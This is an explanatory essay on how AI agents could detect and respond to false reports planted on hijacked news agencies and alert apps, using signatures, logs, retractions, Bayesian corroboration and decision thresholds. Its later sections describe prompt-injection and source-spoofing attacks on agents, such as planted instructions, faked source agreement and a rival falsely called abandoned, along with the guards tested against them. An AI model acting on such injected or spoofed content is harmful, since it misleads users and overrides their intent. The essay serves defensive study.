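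In many newsrooms a second editor reads important stories before publication. This is only a custom, and PAP's intruder bypassed the newsroom altogether. Software could enforce the check by refusing to release a mobilisation report until two people have signed it, but no agency has announced such a system.

### Public logs

A public log is a list to which anyone can compare a message, and to which its keeper can only add. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of everything before it:

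rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and rᵢ is the fingerprint of the log so far. If the keeper changed an old entry, every later fingerprint would change too, and anybody who had saved one would notice. The web already has such logs for certificates, and they let a company find out when an authority has issued a certificate for its domain to somebody else.

For news, each log entry could contain the outlet's name, the time and the story's fingerprint. A program at ČTK could then have compared the log with the stories its editors had approved, and raised an alarm as soon as an unapproved one appeared.

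A log would be particularly useful for detecting changes to old pages, such as Oksana Zabuzhko's 2008 blog post on Ukrainska Pravda. If the log already held the original's fingerprint, the altered post would not match it. If the hackers had managed to sign their version, the log would show a new entry from May 2026. The log would also reduce the damage from replaceable timestamps, since it would record the order of events independently.

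If Kuwait's news agency, KUNA, had logged its false post about American troops, outsiders would know that the post came from its system and when, but not whether a hacker or a confused employee had written it. The log would have made it harder for KUNA to delete the posts and give no explanation for half an hour, as it did.

No such log exists for news on any scale. The nearest equivalent is a shared store of provenance records, which Young and colleagues treat as a subject for research, leaving open whether one central store or many separate ones would be better. Governments could also misuse a log to find out who publishes what, so entries should name organisations rather than individual journalists. The log should store fingerprints rather than full texts, because a permanent official archive of hijacked stories would give hackers copies to link to. After the false Polish radiation warning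 in 2021, hackers spread links to an archived copy.

### Retractions that software can read

Public alerts already have a good model for withdrawing messages. Each CAP message has a unique identifier, and a later message of the type "Cancel" can name the message it withdraws, so no machine has to interpret a sentence such as "there is no radiation threat". In an example from OASIS, officials cancel a false alarm this way, and telephone systems stop making calls, broadcasters announce the cancellation and highway signs return to normal.

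Even this model is ambiguous about cancellations. In 2014 the standard's maintainers noted, in a discussion on the OASIS website, that there were several ways to cancel an alert, each with a slightly different meaning. A program that can't tell whether the danger has passed or never existed may record a false alarm as a real one that ended, as the household alert sensors described earlier do.

News agencies have a partial way to retract false stories. PAP withdrew and annulled its false reports, and NewsML-G2, an IPTC format in which agencies exchange stories, lets a sender mark an item as cancelled so that subscribers' computers can act on it. An agent that found the story through a web search usually doesn't receive the agency's feed. It may see only that the page is gone, which could equally mean that the address has changed.

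Retracting copies is harder still. A retraction could have reached the copy of ČTK's false story on the MSN portal only if the copy had kept the original identifier and MSN's software had checked for cancellations and removed or marked the story. An agent that had already used the story would also have needed to keep the identifier and check it again before acting. Search engines, portals and AI companies would all have to take part, and the web has no common system for this.

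A retraction also needs at least as much protection as the message it withdraws. An intruder in a publishing system could cancel a true report of an attack, and one at an alert console could cancel a real air-raid warning while the missiles were still on their way. If attackers lock an outlet out of its own system, as happened to the Qatari state agency, the outlet can't use that system to disown the false story. A separate key for retractions, kept away from the publishing system, would solve both problems as long as the attackers didn't get that key as well.

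## Would checking other sources catch a false report?

A signature on PAP's mobilisation story could at best have shown who approved it. To find out whether Poland was really calling up 200,000 people, readers had to check another source, such as the prime minister's account on X, and decide how much weight to give a confirmation, a denial or no mention at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can help them weigh each of these.

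### One report

The rule is simplest when written with odds. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that a claim is true nine times for every time it is false, a probability of 90 per cent.

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence, if the event is real ÷ chance of the evidence, if it is not)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a country orders a mobilisation. Its news agency would report a real order with probability 0.99. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each day that a hijacker puts a false report of one on the agency's service. The odds before any report are about 1 to 10,000, and the report multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.00001, or 99,000:

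(1 ÷ 10,000) × 99,000 = 9.9

Odds of 9.9 to 1 mean the report is about 91 per cent likely to be true. For an event with a daily chance of 1 in a million, the same calculation gives odds of 0.099 to 1, or about 9 per cent, so a report from the same agency with the same security is probably false.

The earlier calculation about a call-up gave even odds because it counted mistakes as well as intruders, which made false reports ten times as common. The answer depends heavily on the rate of false reports, which nobody has measured. Attackers have hijacked at least three national news agencies since May 2017 (Qatar's, Czechia's and Poland's), and perhaps Kuwait's as well. If the world has about 150 such agencies, that is four cases in some 520,000 agency-days, which gives a crude estimate of a 1 in 130,000 chance that a given agency carries a false story of any kind on a given day. The true average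 must be higher, since this list is surely incomplete, and the rate must be far higher for an agency near a war a week before an election.

A real mobilisation is more likely in a tense week than in a quiet one, but attackers can also choose a tense week for a false report, so it isn't obvious whether a crisis should make a reader trust a report of mobilisation more or less. The false report that American troops were leaving Kuwait appeared in a week when people were already half expecting such news.

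### A second report

A matching report from a second channel multiplies the odds again. The multiplier is the chance that the second channel would carry the story if the event were real, divided by the chance that it would carry the story if the first channel had been hijacked. A newspaper that reprints whatever PAP sends would carry the story in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such newspapers print it.

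If the second channel has its own reporters and hijackings of the two channels are independent, its confirmation multiplies the odds that the story is true by 99,000. If an attacker who controls the first channel also controls the second 1 per cent of the time, confirmation multiplies the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. The table shows how likely the story is to be true after both channels have carried it.

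| Chance that the second channel carries the story if the first is hijacked | Odds multiplied by | Event with a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 | Event with a daily chance of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (coincidence) | 99,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 99 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 99% | 49% |
| 50% | 2 | 95% | 16% |
| 99% (a copy) | 1 | 91% | 9% |

Almost any second source is reassuring for the more common event. But with a 1 per cent overlap, two reports of the rarer event leave the reader no surer than one report of the common event would.

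Nobody knows which row applies to a given pair of channels. The lower rows look more realistic when both channels have the same owner. Attackers reached the Qatari agency's website, Twitter account and YouTube channel, and both PAP's wire and its website. At ČTK, they reached the public website but not the wire. Separate ownership helps, but four Ukrainian outlets carried the same false story from Avdiivka on one day.

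### Telling a copy from a confirmation

News sites copy one another quickly. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) traced stories through all the online content that French news media produced in 2013. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, and much of what they published was copied text. Four minutes is hardly enough time to confirm a report with a ministry's press office. Agreement between outlets in the first few minutes, when an agent watching for breaking news will be reading, is therefore weak evidence that a report is true.

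Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) worked this out in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a study of how to find the truth when databases disagree. Two accurate sources will agree on most facts without copying, so their agreement on a true fact says little about whether one copied the other. Agreement on the same wrong answer is much harder to explain by chance. Suppose each source is wrong 5 per cent of the time and there are 100 possible wrong answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer with probability

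0.05² ÷ 100 = 0.000025

If one of them copies 80 per cent of its entries from the other, the probability that they share a wrong answer is about 0.04, 1,600 times as high as for independent sources. Copying raises the probability that they share a correct answer by only about 4 per cent. The method starts by guessing which answers are true, uses shared errors to find probable copiers, gives the copiers' votes less weight and then guesses again, repeating until the results settle. Without this correction, a few copies of an inaccurate source can outvote the accurate ones.

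In the false Czech story about a murder plot, the hacker misspelled Peter Pellegrini's name in the headline. A second site with the same misspelling would almost certainly have copied it. Most copies don't contain such an obvious clue, and this method of detecting copying needs many past stories, so it wouldn't work on a single breaking report. But an agent's developer could use it in advance to find which sites regularly reprint PAP, and have the agent treat those sites and PAP as one source.

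On the day of a report, an agent can check whether outlets copied one another by looking for a credit line, identical wording and the order in which the items appeared. New information is a better sign of separate reporting than new wording, because a language model can reword a story in seconds. An outlet that quotes an official it has telephoned, or shows its own photograph of the scene, has probably done some of its own reporting.

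Programs copy from one another too. On the night of the Air Alert hack, the separate service eTryvoga also sent out false warnings because it took its alert data from the same official source. News Made Clear's *False nuclear warnings sent after Ukraine’s air alert app was hacked* (2026) reports the eTryvoga operator's account, but the site uses AI to research and write its articles, so it is a weaker source than the operator's own statement would be. eTryvoga had not been hacked, and it did not pass on the Russian message about a nuclear alert. Someone who distrusted that odd message on Air Alert and checked eTryvoga would have found the radiation warning there without the message.

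Outsiders usually can't see whether two accounts share a login or a posting tool, but past posts give a hint. If a ministry's main and regional channels have posted the same text within seconds of each other for months, one system probably feeds them all. Two sources can also share some causes of error but not others. Ukraine's military passes checked information on threats to the Air Alert app's team, 24 Kanal reported, so a military mistake could put the same false missile warning on both the app and the Air Force's own channel. An intruder at the app's control panel would affect only the app, so the Air Force's channel is a good check on a hijacked panel.

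Developers shouldn't leave this counting to the model. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were swayed by repeated claims even when the same user had posted both times, and one of the attacks in Wang and Saxena's trading tests was to fake agreement between sources.

### From messaging apps to television in Israel

Evidence from Israel suggests that in wartime even a broadcaster with its own newsroom sometimes should not count as a second source. *Israel*, published by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, presents findings by FakeReporter, an Israeli group that monitors disinformation. When the war with Iran began in late February 2026, popular Telegram channels gained tens of thousands of Israeli subscribers within 72 hours, and some passed half a million. Military censorship slows the official media, and people under fire want news at once. The anonymous channels take real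 journalists' work, remove the credits and mix it with unverified material.

During both the June 2025 war and the February 2026 war, major Israeli broadcasters aired unchecked clips from social media that turned out to be old or AI-made. One broadcaster presented flight simulator footage as real bombing in Iran. FakeReporter also found that foreign networks were promoting pro-Iranian messages in Hebrew, and that influential Israeli supporters of the government repeated some of that content because it embarrassed their opponents.

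None of this required anyone to hijack a broadcaster. An agent looking for corroboration could find a clip on both Telegram and national television and count two sources, even though the television station had taken it from Telegram. Items in private groups are even harder to trace because people forward them without saying where they came from. Asking another AI system doesn't solve the problem either, since X's chatbot Grok repeatedly identified fabricated material as real during the war.

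*Ballistic Fakes*, by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), analysed 592 fact-checks that 50 organisations published about the earlier war, in June 2025. Among the Israeli fact-checks, 34 per cent dealt with claims from mainstream media, compared with 2 per cent worldwide. Fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and Israeli ones may simply watch their own television more closely than foreign ones do, so the 34 per cent is not an estimate of how much Israeli news was false. FakeReporter's monitoring covers February 2026, but there is no comparable count for that period.

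According to The Jerusalem Post, more than 70 per cent of the false content in the study was genuine footage taken out of context. An agent could catch many of those clips by searching for earlier copies, which would help more than counting the channels that had aired them. If a broadcaster would air 90 per cent of real clips and 30 per cent of convincing fakes (these numbers are also invented), the fact that it aired a clip only triples the odds that the clip is real.

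### When nobody else has the story

If a true report would have reached a second channel by now with probability 0.9, that channel would be silent with probability 0.1 if the event is real and nearly 1 if it is not, so its silence cuts the odds that the report is true tenfold. The probability that the mobilisation report is true falls from 91 per cent to about 50, and the probability for the report of the rarer event falls from 9 per cent to 1.

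The longer a report goes without appearing on a second channel, the less likely it is to be true. Suppose half of all true reports of a mobilisation would reach the second channel within 5 minutes, 90 per cent within 20 minutes and 99 per cent within an hour. If the report still hasn't appeared there, it is 83 per cent likely to be true after 5 minutes, 50 per cent after 20 and 9 per cent after an hour. To make this estimate, an agent needs to know how quickly each channel normally picks up reports of that kind, which it could learn from the channel's archive.

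Silence is most useful as evidence against a report when it comes from whoever would know first and want to announce it. On the night of 6 March 2026, Israeli commandos raided the Lebanese town of Nabi Sheet. *The Nabi Sheet Information Cascade* (2026), by the Beirut press freedom centre SKeyes, describes how Lebanese Telegram and WhatsApp channels reported within minutes that Hezbollah had ambushed the force and captured soldiers. Hezbollah's own statement confirmed only clashes and an Israeli retreat. Hezbollah might have kept a capture quiet for a few hours to protect the prisoners, but it would have had every reason to announce it eventually. Its failure to claim any prisoners was stronger evidence than the number of channels reporting them.

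Silence from other sources is weaker evidence that a report is false where censors can block true reports. EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires* notes, in its account of fake videos of missile damage, that all journalists and members of the public in Israel are subject to a military censor. If the censor blocked half of the true reports in the example, silence would cut the odds that the mobilisation report is true by less than half, and the report would still be about 84 per cent likely to be true. Silence from two channels can also amount to only one piece of evidence, if both are waiting for the same spokesperson to call back.

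A denial is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a government would deny a real call-up once in 1,000 cases, and would deny a false report of one within 15 minutes half the time. Its denial would multiply the odds that the mobilisation report is true by 0.002, lowering the probability from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. Governments do deny true reports of secret military operations, so the chance of denying a true report would be much higher for those.

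### How long would the checks have taken?

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization* records that the false PAP story had Prime Minister Donald Tusk announcing the mobilisation. A real announcement would have appeared on his own channels at least as early as on PAP's wire, so its absence there was already evidence at 2.01 pm that the story was false. Under Poland's constitution, the president orders a mobilisation at the prime minister's request, so readers could also have checked the president's office. The president at the time, Andrzej Duda, was from the rival political camp and had no reason to help Tusk hide anything. The official journal would not have helped, because the story said that the mobilisation "will be announced" on 1 July, a month later.

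The table sets out when each check could have helped. Times for Air Alert count from the first false warning, at 22.47.

| Check | Connection to the hijacked channel | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| *PAP, 31 May 2024* | | |
| Prime minister's and president's channels | None known | No announcement, from the first minute |
| PAP's wire | The hijacked channel itself | Story withdrawn after 8 minutes |
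| PAP's statement | Same organisation | Denial after 15 minutes |
| Prime minister's chief of staff, on X | None known | Denial after about 15 minutes |
| *Air Alert, 1 November 2026* | | |
| Kyiv's street sirens | Separate system | Silent, from the first minute |
| State emergency alerts to phones | Separate system | No nuclear warning, from the first minute |
| eTryvoga | Same alert data | The same false warnings, about a minute later |
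| Air Force's Telegram channel | Supplies data to the app | Denial after 15 minutes |
| Kyiv city authorities | Separate system | Denial after about 45 minutes |

PAP's withdrawal was persuasive even though it came through the channel that the attacker had used. An agency hardly ever withdraws a true report of a mobilisation within eight minutes, and an intruder would gain little by withdrawing a false one. BECID dates the agency's full statement to fifteen minutes after publication, about the same time as the government's denial. The second copy of the story then appeared at 2.20. For a few minutes the newest item about a Polish mobilisation was the false one, so a program that gave priority to the latest report would have gone from the right answer back to the wrong one.

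The eight-minute figure comes from an Associated Press report that The Independent carried. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also gives it, but the Alliance compiled its entry from other people's reports and may only be repeating the AP. So the figure probably has one source, though a good one.

The fastest way to check Air Alert's warnings was to compare them with the sirens and the state's own alerts, which worked only because both were silent. The false warnings also contradicted what people already knew. A woman in Lviv told the BBC that the word "nuclear" frightened her until she saw the reference to street fighting in Kyiv, according to News Made Clear. Lviv's loudspeakers would have been a bad check because some of them ran on the app's data.

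The official statements came later. UNN's *The State Emergency Service confirmed that the alert systems were functioning properly* (2026) appears beside a list of the Ukrainian agency's other headlines. If their times are in UTC, as they seem to be, UNN reported a possible hack at 22.56, six minutes ahead of the Air Force, and the Kyiv authorities' denial at 23.31. However, an editor may have added the mention of hacking to the earlier headline afterwards. By midnight the digital ministry had told people how to get warnings without the app, and its first advice was to turn on the emergency alerts that mobile networks send. An agent would need a list of these alternatives before the attack, with a note of which channels share data.

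### Where the method fails

A true exclusive looks like a hijacking at first, because no other outlet has reported it. If rivals match a scoop within ten minutes only 5 per cent of the time, ten minutes of silence lowers the odds that the report is true by only 5 per cent. An agent that treated every uncorroborated report as suspect would reject some of the best journalism. It could even have misjudged the Czech hijacking, because the daily Deník N was the first to report that ČTK's website had been hacked, and for a short while no other source backed its true report against the story on the agency's own site.

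The agent has to consider whether other outlets would have the story by now. A document leaked to one reporter may stay exclusive for days, but an explosion in a capital or an order to 200,000 people cannot, because too many people would see it or receive it. The trading programs that ignored the false AP tweet in 2013 were right to do so because other outlets would have had the story too, but they would have been wrong to ignore an AP investigation just because no one else had reported it.

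During an internet blackout, a search that finds no local reports can look the same to an agent whether the press has nothing to report or cannot publish. On the morning of the BadeSaba hack, with most Iranians reportedly cut off from the internet and several news sites down, silence from the Iranian press would have been little evidence either way. An agent can check whether a silent outlet has published anything else since the report. If it has carried football scores and weather since the supposed mobilisation, its silence on the mobilisation is some evidence that the report is false. If its last item is older than the report, the agent should not change its estimate of whether the report is true.

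Checking other sources fails most seriously when an attacker controls several channels, as in Qatar in 2017 and in Russia in 2026. Even a perfect count of owners and logins would have shown only that the channels amounted to one source. To find out whether the report was true, a reader needed a source the attacker couldn't control, such as a foreign embassy, a person on the spot or, for a radiation warning, a public radiation monitor.

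Other sources are slowest at night, when the attackers struck in Qatar, Ukraine and Russia. With fewer editors and press officers awake, even a true report would take longer to reach a second channel, so twenty minutes of silence at 3 am is weaker evidence that a report is false than twenty minutes at noon. An agent that learned from daytime news how quickly reports are confirmed would become confident too early that an unconfirmed night-time report was false, and could dismiss a true one.

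## What should an agent do when a trusted source reports something drastic?

An agent that puts the chance of a real Polish mobilisation at 50 per cent still has to decide whether to cancel its user's trip to Warsaw. The right choice depends on what the user would gain or lose by cancelling, as well as on the probability. For the same reason, people leave the building when they hear a fire alarm, even if they think it is probably a drill.

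### When a doubtful report is worth acting on

Let p be the probability that the report is true, G what acting gains if it is true, and L what acting loses if it is false, each compared with doing nothing. On average, acting pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (G + L)

These numbers are invented. Taking shelter might gain 1,000 if a missile is coming and lose 1, for a broken night's sleep, if it isn't. The threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, so the person should go if the warning has more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. Selling all of a person's shares might gain only 1 if bad news is true, since prices will have fallen before the order goes through, and lose 3 if it is false. The threshold is then 3 ÷ 4, so selling makes sense only if the news has more than a 75 per cent chance of being true.

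If a report is 9 per cent likely to be true, the earlier figure for one agency's report of a very rare event, sheltering gains about 89 on average (0.09 × 1,000 − 0.91 × 1), while selling loses about 2.6 (0.09 × 1 − 0.91 × 3). The person should therefore shelter but not sell their shares.

How sure an agent must be that a message is true depends on the action, so messages from the same app can need different thresholds. Leaving the shelter on an all-clear gains 1 if the message is true and loses 1,000 if it is false, so the threshold is 99.9 per cent. An agent that gave everything from Air Alert the same trust score would handle either the alarms or the all-clears badly.

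Nobody can measure G and L exactly, but that hardly matters for sheltering. Even if the gain were only 100, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. The rule is less useful when the gain and loss are close, because small changes in the estimates can then reverse the answer.

### Small steps, limits and delays

After reading PAP's story, the traveller's agent could look up the cancellation terms and reserve a refundable room elsewhere, without cancelling anything. The traveller would lose little from these steps if the story were false, so the agent needs little evidence to take them. They also protect the traveller less than cancelling would, because a real call-up could leave them with a worthless ticket.

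Limiting the size of an action shrinks G and L in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the threshold. But it reduces the damage when the agent's estimate of p is wrong, which is likely, since nobody has measured how often hijackings happen. Wang and Saxena's trading agent traded about $16,000 of its $20,000 on each false report. A limit of a tenth of the account would have reduced that to $2,000, but the agent would also have made much less from true news. The limit should apply to the agent's combined actions on one event. Otherwise the agent could sell another tenth each time a website reprinted the story.

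A waiting period gives other sources time to confirm or deny a report, but the delay may reduce the gain from acting. In the earlier example, a mobilisation report was 91 per cent likely to be true, and 90 per cent of true reports reached a second channel within 20 minutes. If a correct sale gains 1 and a mistaken one loses 3, selling at once is worth 0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 3, or 0.64 on average. An agent that waits and sells only on confirmation would sell 82 per cent of the time, and almost never on a false report. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the gain by less than about 22 per cent. A saver adjusting a pension could easily wait 20 minutes, but a trader whose whole advantage is speed could not.

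Nobody should wait 20 minutes to confirm a missile warning. There, the agent should pass on the warning and check it afterwards.

### Asking a person first

Human approval helps most when the person has evidence that the agent lacks. If the agent asks only "PAP reports mobilisation. Cancel the hotel?", the traveller gets no information beyond what came from the hijacked source. A better message would list which other channels the agent checked and what it found there.

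Requests for approval also take up people's attention. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) tests a guard that stops an agent before any action the guard cannot trace to the user's request or the work so far. On simulated office tasks, a language model simply asked to judge each action interrupted 30.5 per cent of successful runs. The guard interrupted 12.8 per cent, still about one in eight. People who get that many requests will probably start to approve them without reading.

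The thresholds suggest that an agent should ask its owner before selling everything, but should need no permission to wake them for an air-raid warning. Approval works worst at night, because a sleeping owner can't stop a bad trade or approve a good one.

### Saying who made the claim

An agent that only answers questions can still do harm by repeating a false story as fact. A careful answer at 2.05 pm on the day of the PAP hack would have been something like: "PAP's service carried a report at 2 pm that Poland will call up 200,000 people. Neither the prime minister nor the president has announced it, and no other outlet has reported it independently." The traveller can then judge the claim and will recognise a retraction when one comes. That answer is too long for an emergency, so an alert should begin with "Go to the shelter" and name the source on the next line.

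Attribution does much less to protect the agent. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had agents choose between two software packages, one of which falsely described its rival as abandoned. When they relabelled every description as its publisher's own statement, the agent still chose the dishonest package in all 72 trials. It repeated the label and then reasoned from the claim. Adding a valid digital signature reduced the figure only to 69, and in half of the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Words such as "PAP reports" are therefore useful to a human reader, but a developer who wants to limit what the agent does should write that limit into the program.

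Attribution can also disappear when agents pass messages to one another. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted through chains of five agents, each summarising the text for the next. When all five agents used the same model, 63 per cent of the claims kept their original meaning. When each used a different model, 31 per cent did, and 21 per cent ended up contradicting the original. The models were small, and the prompt asked for a "verified" summary without giving them a way to verify it, which may have encouraged embellishment.

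Cao and Dou then attached a record to each claim, giving its source and whether anything supported it. More than 96 per cent of the claims kept their meaning in the same-model chains. The record preserves a false claim as accurately as a true one, but any warning about missing support stays attached to the claim.

### Removing a retracted story

Many agents keep a memory between conversations. The traveller's agent might have stored the PAP article, a summary that Poland was mobilising, and a note that the user no longer wanted to go there. Deleting the article after PAP withdrew it would leave the other two entries in place.

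He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose that an agent record what each stored statement rests on. When a source turns out to be false, the program follows the record forward and checks everything built on it:

a statement keeps its support only if at least one complete set of its grounds contains nothing revoked

The note about the trip would remain valid only if the user had another reason to decide against Warsaw, such as a rail strike. The old entries stay in the history, marked as revoked, so the agent can still explain why it cancelled a booking in May.

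He and Yu also store a message from somebody else as an "attributed report", never as an observed event. This works well for a hijacked outlet because the record "PAP's service carried a report of a call-up" is still true after the retraction, even though the retraction removes the only support for "Poland is calling up civilians".

The evidence for their design is thin so far. In 24 cases they wrote themselves, the program blocked or qualified all 19 unsupported statements and let through the five supported ones, while a simpler rule that looked only at source labels let through 18 of the unsupported ones. These cases tested the program's logic without a language model. They also concern what an agent says about itself and its user, so applying the design to news goes beyond what was tested.

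An agent that had passed the story on would also need a list of everyone it told, so that it could send them a correction. Such lists can easily become incomplete. In Cao and Dou's same-model chains, between 6 and 16 per cent of the records at each stage failed at least one completeness check. If the failures were independent, only about 60 per cent of the claims would have an intact record at every stage. The true share is probably higher, because failures are likely to cluster on the same difficult claims.

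A correction can't undo a completed sale, and it may itself be false, since an intruder can also send retractions. The agent should therefore treat each retraction as a new report and decide how much evidence it needs before acting on it. It can mark a news story as disputed as soon as the outlet withdraws it, because doing so does little harm if the retraction is false, but it should require much stronger evidence before telling people to leave a shelter.

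### Systems that track sources inside an agent

Researchers built several systems in 2026 that trace each of an agent's steps back to a source, mostly to stop planted instructions, and they do that well. AuthGraph, which Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, plans a task using only the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The plan lists which tool each important value should come from. If a hotel listing contains a flight code, the program refuses to book that flight, because flight codes must come from the flight search. On a standard set of tests with GPT-4o, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. The paper does not cover attackers who corrupt the authoritative source itself, so AuthGraph would accept a false flight code from the flight search.

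Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Iqbal and two colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to learn where each kind of value normally comes from, and sends unclear cases to a language model. It blocked 94.3 per cent of successful injections and allowed about 95 per cent of legitimate runs. It checks only actions, so an agent that told its user that Poland was mobilising would not trigger it. Sequeira and Iqbal also concede that it won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one, and a false story on a real agency's site poses the same problem.

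Two unrelated systems share the name ProvenanceGuard. One is the guard from She and colleagues described above, which would accept a hotel cancellation if it could trace the decision to an article the agent had read. The other, *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026), splits an answer into separate claims and checks whether the source it names supports each one. It caught all 50 wrong attributions planted in medical answers. In a harder test with many similar sources, it identified both the right source and its relation to the claim only 23 per cent of the time. The system is not meant to show that a source is correct.

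Louck and colleagues come closest to a useful test for hijacked news, with a program that checks whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about a given subject. For example, a software publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's package abandoned. When used to decide which descriptions needed cutting, the check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices.

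A strict version of this rule would reject nearly all journalism, because news agencies exist to report on other people. A newspaper with evidence that a minister took a bribe should report it, even though it has no official standing to do so. But some events, such as a mobilisation or a declaration of martial law, happen only when a particular official announces them. For those, an agent could treat the agency's story as a prompt to check the official's own channel. That check would have exposed the PAP story within a minute. It would not have helped with the false post on the Czech prime minister's account or the false alarms on Air Alert, because the hijacked channels were the official ones.

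| System | What it checks | Would it notice a false story on PAP's real service? |
|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph | Each value came from the expected tool | No |
| Agent-Sentry | Actions resemble past legitimate ones | No, except perhaps an unusual action |
| ProvenanceGuard (She and colleagues) | The action traces back to the request or earlier steps | No |
| ProvenanceGuard (Alvarez and colleagues) | The named source supports the claim | No, because PAP's page does support it |
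| Standing check | The speaker may make claims about this subject | Yes, if only the government may announce a mobilisation |
| He and Yu's record of grounds | What each stored statement rests on | Not at first, but it helps after a retraction |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that a citation can be present without being relevant, and relevant without supporting the claim. A citation to a hijacked page passes all three tests, even though the claim is false. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) offers a method that could measure how much a source's authority affects an agent's actions. It keeps a claim and its position in the text fixed and changes only the authority of its source. A version for news could attribute the same call-up report to PAP, a blog and the president's office, and record what the agent did each time.

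### When the alarm is real

An agent that doubts true warnings can get people killed, and true warnings are far more common than hijacked ones. Air Alert has been warning Ukrainians since 2022, and the hijacking of 1 November 2026 is the only one described here. The tools for detecting fabrication are also poor. The models that Zhang and Stadie tested labelled 46 per cent of genuine news passages as fabricated. An assistant that filtered air-raid warnings with the same error rate would hide nearly half of the real ones.

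For warnings that call for a quick and easy response, this objection seems decisive. The agent should relay the warning at once and send its doubts in a second message. A threshold of 0.1 per cent does let anyone who controls the app send a city's residents to their basements, and repeated false alarms do harm that the simple calculation leaves out. If each one makes a person 1 per cent less likely to shelter during the next real attack, that adds 10 to L, raising it from 1 to 11 and the threshold to about 1.1 per cent. Almost any warning from a real alert app would still exceed that.

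Whether to drive out of the city is a harder decision. Suppose leaving gains 300 if a nuclear warning is true and loses 30 if it is false, because people crash on crowded roads. Leaving is then worthwhile only if the warning has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being true, which is close to the probability of the doubtful report in the earlier example. An agent should admit that it can't settle a choice this close and leave it to the person.

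Delay is costly in markets too, since a fund that waits for a second source will often trade after the price has moved. But checks can be fast, as the trading programs that avoided the 2013 crash showed. Their owners would occasionally have missed a profit on a true exclusive, but avoiding the false ones is worth that if the threshold for selling is anywhere near 75 per cent.

### What the companies promise

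The brokerage Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' AI agents in May 2026. It relies mainly on spending limits and on customers watching what their agents do. Robinhood (2026) says an agent can spend only the money in a separate account, and customers get a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Agents will show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". According to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*, the agent must wait for approval on certain trades.

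Customers can also give up that check. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told to act without approval can place trades unconfirmed, may use "incomplete or outdated information", and may be hard to stop in real time. The customer is then notified after the sale. The same page suggests having an agent read news and social media sentiment to build a case for or against a share, but it describes no check on whether that news is genuine, and the customer bears the risk.

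In *GenAI*, FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, suggests that firms consider where people should supervise agents, how to restrict agents and how to track their decisions, but it sets no limits. OpenAI and Anthropic also leave most of the choice to developers through the domain lists described earlier, which set no threshold for acting on a story.

### Many agents on one feed

An alarm has worked if everyone in Kyiv takes shelter, but when everyone's agent sells the same shares on the same headline, each sale lowers the price for the next seller, and owners might lose, for example, twice as much as they otherwise would. An agent that expects the others to sell also has a reason to sell first, even if it doubts the story.

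Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, in June. They warned that agents trained on similar data, or reacting the same way to the same signals, could make correlated trades and amplify market stress.

The Information reports that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, about one for every 400 customers. Suppose a false story has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each agent into selling. If the agents err independently, about 7,000 will sell, and the number will rarely be more than 200 away from that. If they all run the same model on the same feed, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 70,000 sell at once. The average is the same in both cases, but a market can absorb 7,000 small orders far more easily than 70,000.

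Real agents are somewhere in between. Customers choose their own, but a few companies make most of the assistants on Robinhood's compatibility list, and many of those agents probably search the same indexes. If each of the 70,000 accounts held $20,000 and its agent traded like Wang and Saxena's, one false story could produce $1.1 billion of orders. Actual balances may be much smaller, and 70,000 accounts are still small in total compared with the professional firms whose programs were already reading the news in 2013.

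Developers could make each agent wait a random number of minutes before a large trade, which would spread the orders out and allow time for a denial to arrive. The agents with the longest waits would get the worst prices when the news was true, so customers might well switch the delay off. A broker could enforce the delay for everyone. It could also pause all agents' orders in a share when thousands of them sold it within a minute, but that would also block customers who had good reason to sell.

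Robinhood can see every order from these accounts, but it says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the lawmakers worry that this position could let platforms avoid the usual investor protections. Exchanges can halt trading themselves, but the market-wide halt in American share trading begins only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent in a day, and the false AP tweet moved it by only about 1 per cent.
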